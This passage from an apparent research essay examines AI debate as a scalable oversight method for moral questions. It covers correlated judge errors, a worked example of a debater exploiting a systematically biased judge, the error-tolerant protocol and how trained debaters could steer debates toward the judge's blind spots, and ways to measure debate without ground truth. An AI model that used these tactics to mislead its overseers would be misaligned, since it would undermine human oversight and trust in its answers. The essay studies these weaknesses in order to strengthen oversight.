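Twenty verdicts are also weaker evidence than they seem if they all come from the same upbringing. The blog version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may fail on tasks that are hard to supervise because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Adding judges does not necessarily help, because their errors can be correlated too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of jurors that were copies of the same small Qwen3 model.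 At a correlation of 0.95, averaging 100 such jurors is about as good as averaging 1.05 independent ones. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors. People from different moral traditions may be less alike, but where they differ most, they also disagree about what counts as an error.

Judgements that are consistent with each other can still all be wrong. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano argued that lasting disagreements usually come from differing worldviews, each nearly self-consistent. An atheist might object that explaining life by God replaces one complex thing with a more complex one. A believer may answer that God is perfectly simple, which follows from the believer's other beliefs. The atheist can attack any step, and the believer will have an answer from within the same system. Neither side is hiding anything, and both may know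 exactly where they disagree, but a judge who already shares one of the worldviews will probably find its answers sufficient.

### When a judge may trust an intuition

Suppose a judge of the mere addition paradox is 90% sure of each of the two premises, 98% sure that "better than" is transitive and 90% sure that B is worse than A. These four claims cannot all be true, so their chances of being false must add up to at least 100%. The judge's doubts add up to only 32%, so the judge has to become less sure of at least one of them.

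Logic does not determine which claim that should be. The judge may reasonably keep believing that B is worse without knowing which premise is false, just as Bob can reject an argument that a composite number is prime. But the judge is relying only on a strong reaction to the conclusion, not on a calculation like Bob's.

How much that reaction should count depends on what "true" means. If the judge's own standards decide what is true, a firm reaction is part of those standards, and Alice has to show that it conflicts with something the judge cares about more. If there are moral facts, the reaction is only evidence about them, and might be a prejudice. If the correct answer is what the judge would endorse after reflection, the debate should be about whether the judge would still have the reaction then.

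Irving and colleagues noted that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether arguments could change moral sentiments that are wrong to begin with. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and measuring whether the bias changes as debates grow from one step to two or three.

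A judge who must accept whatever follows from plausible steps has to accept that the 10^50-year headache is worse than torture. Letting the judge reject any conclusion that feels wrong avoids this, but then the judge can never learn from a debate that a feeling was mistaken. One compromise would be to treat the intuition as a claim that the debaters can dispute. Alice could say that nobody's feelings about such long periods are reliable. Bob could reply that the judge's objection doesn't depend on the headache's length, because torture destroys things in a person's life that a headache leaves intact.

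AI systems may have moral intuitions of this kind too. A model trained on millions of moral judgements might predict very well what someone would endorse after reflection, but be unable to give steps that support the prediction, as with the meaning of a Klingon word. In an ordinary debate, its correct prediction could lose to a false one backed by a long argument. Imitative generalisation might help if people could read and check notes on what the model had learned.

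### A judge who errs in one direction

In the cases so far, the judge's answers have mostly been right or only randomly wrong. Charlie Steiner, discussing Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol, asked what would happen if people consistently rated negative-sounding claims as improbable and positive-sounding claims as probable. Alice can use this bias because she writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue. Bob could try to protect himself by predicting the judge's answers, but those answers may be inconsistent with each other. Steiner thought Alice could then catch Bob either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting himself.

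The spectrum argument shows how this could happen. Suppose the judge accepts all 50 steps, and accepts that together they imply the conclusion, but would reject the conclusion if asked about it directly. The tree has one level and ρ is 50, so a consistency error at that level is worth up to 1/50 to Alice. Bob agrees with the judge and gives the conclusion a probability of zero:

- If he then predicts the judge's answer to each step, he gives every step 100%, which implies that the conclusion is certain. Alice has said that zero was too low, and she receives 1/50, or 0.02.
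- If he stays consistent, he says that exactly one step is false and gives each of them 98%. Alice picks any step and says that 98% is too low. The judge accepts the step, and she receives 0.02 again.
- If he had given the conclusion 100% from the start, she would have received only (1/50)^2, or 0.0004.

Bob therefore does best by agreeing that the headache is worse than torture. The judge rejects that conclusion, but this never affects the result because the judge rules only on steps.

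Irving replied by separating two questions: whether expanding the whole argument tree would give safe answers despite the judge's errors, and whether training with debate would produce the same answers. A systematic bias can make even the full expansion give unsafe answers, and then it doesn't matter how well debate reproduces them. This failure differs from obfuscation because a judge who went through all 50 steps of the spectrum would accept every one.

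Irving hoped that some protocols could withstand certain kinds of systematic error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes one. The protocol assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule the judge on any questions, up to that fraction. A saved copy of Bob decides which answers to overrule, which keeps his choices consistent, and the designers test the copy on random questions to check that it does not overrule too many. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors in any ε-fraction of the answers.

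This would solve the headache problem, because Bob could overrule one of the 50 steps, but he could defeat any honest argument with 50 necessary steps in the same way. The principle that agreed with 18 of 20 cases would survive if he could overrule three of them, but not four.

The post points out that it matters a great deal which questions ε refers to. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of the moral questions that come up in ordinary life, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards that 1%. They might, for example, ask the judge to compare a pain that lasts 10^40 years with one that lasts 10^41, which few people have any practice doing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern that training pressure on AI systems that do safety research concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

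Measuring errors over a very broad range of questions creates the opposite problem. One commenter on the post imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overrule the answers to all of them. The same could happen in ethics. If ε is 1% and there are a million equally common moral questions, Bob may overrule 10,000 answers. He could then overrule all 200 answers that a particular dilemma depends on, which would leave Alice with nothing to rely on.

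Another commenter asked how anyone could choose ε without correct answers to check the judge's against. The reply suggested using larger teams with more expertise and time, where that gives more accurate answers. Otherwise, developers could increase ε until the system became less useful, then reduce it slightly. The reply conceded that this second method would base ε on competitiveness rather than safety. On moral questions, the larger team might have the same bias as the original judge, and their agreement would make the bias look like accuracy.

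Irving and Askell thought that debate might amplify a judge's existing tendencies. A judge who gives up a bias once someone points it out could reach unbiased answers, while one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed could become more biased. They suspected that debate works above some threshold of ability, but called this only an intuition and said the threshold might vary by question. When an answer depends on a disagreement between people, they would have the AI system choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or leave the matter to further human deliberation. Waiting is usually safe, but some decisions can't be delayed, such as what to do when a car's brakes fail.

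### Measuring the advantage without an answer key

Debate is meant for questions that have no other source of truth, but on those questions researchers cannot tell whether the right side won. Irving and Askell therefore recommended starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. Later researchers have mostly done this, even on divisive subjects. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges with strong prior beliefs on claims about COVID-19 and the climate that people dispute but evidence can settle. Elasky and colleagues say their question is limited to "verifiable domains".

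Researchers can sometimes test debate on a value question when they know only part of the answer. For example, they may not know which applicant an employer should hire, but they know that the name on the résumé should not matter. They could run the same hiring debate with two different names and count how often the verdict changes. This would measure one bias, but not whether the verdicts were otherwise right.

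Another approach is to use the debater's own opinion in place of the truth. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) selected, from 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, the 145 that four language models answered consistently. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. However, a second AI judge, which compared individual arguments without knowing the models' views, rated arguments against those views as clearer and more relevant.

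These results are about sincerity, and a model can sincerely hold a mistaken moral view. The models also often chose the judge's side when they learned that the judge disagreed with them. The judge was much less flexible, picking the same side about 85% of the time across repeated debates on the same question, whichever models were debating. The researchers concluded that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role.

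Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, score how well a model defends its verdict, so they don't need a correct answer. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas. An AI judge identified the type of argument each model used and asked the critical questions for that type. Two AI judges then scored whether the replies were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. A model that appeals to consequences and one that appeals to duty can both score well. The method catches contradictions and false premises, but it would probably miss an obfuscated argument, as cross-examination would.

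Researchers have to infer how debate would work on value questions from how it works on factual ones, where the arguments have mostly been short. That inference is risky if truth's advantage shrinks as arguments get longer. Suppose a false argument has one flawed step and the judge checks 20 steps at random. If the judge finds no error, they accept the argument 70% of the time.

| Steps in the argument | True conclusions accepted | False conclusions accepted | Truth's advantage (percentage points) |
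|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 0% | 70 |
| 100 | 70% | 56% | 14 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 68.6% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 70% | 69.86% | 0.14 |

An experiment with 20-step arguments would make debate look excellent, but it wouldn't help predict how debate performs with 1,000 steps. To have an 80% chance of detecting truth's advantage, researchers would need about 180 true and 180 false arguments at 100 steps, and about 17,000 of each at 1,000 steps. Nobody has measured how the advantage actually changes with length, and it would fall more slowly if debaters could guide the judge towards the flaw.

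The existing results do not fill this gap. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the questions in their 2026 study of human judges did not require many steps of reasoning. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyzed earlier work on simple oversight methods and found that some of the methods' success probably came from human evaluators knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

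Researchers could measure the effect of argument length by giving the same judges and debaters factual questions whose arguments have 20, 100 and 1,000 steps. If truth's advantage fell sharply, short factual debates would be a poor guide to long moral ones. If it did not, researchers would still have to assume that people who judge factual debates well also judge moral debates well, which Irving and Askell list as an open question. They expect comparisons between two sets of debate rules to carry over to new settings better than any particular accuracy figure.

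In the hospital debate, a test of this kind could cover forecasts of how long each treatment would extend patients' lives, because the outcomes eventually become known. But no outcome will show how many extra weeks for adults are worth as much as decades for one child.
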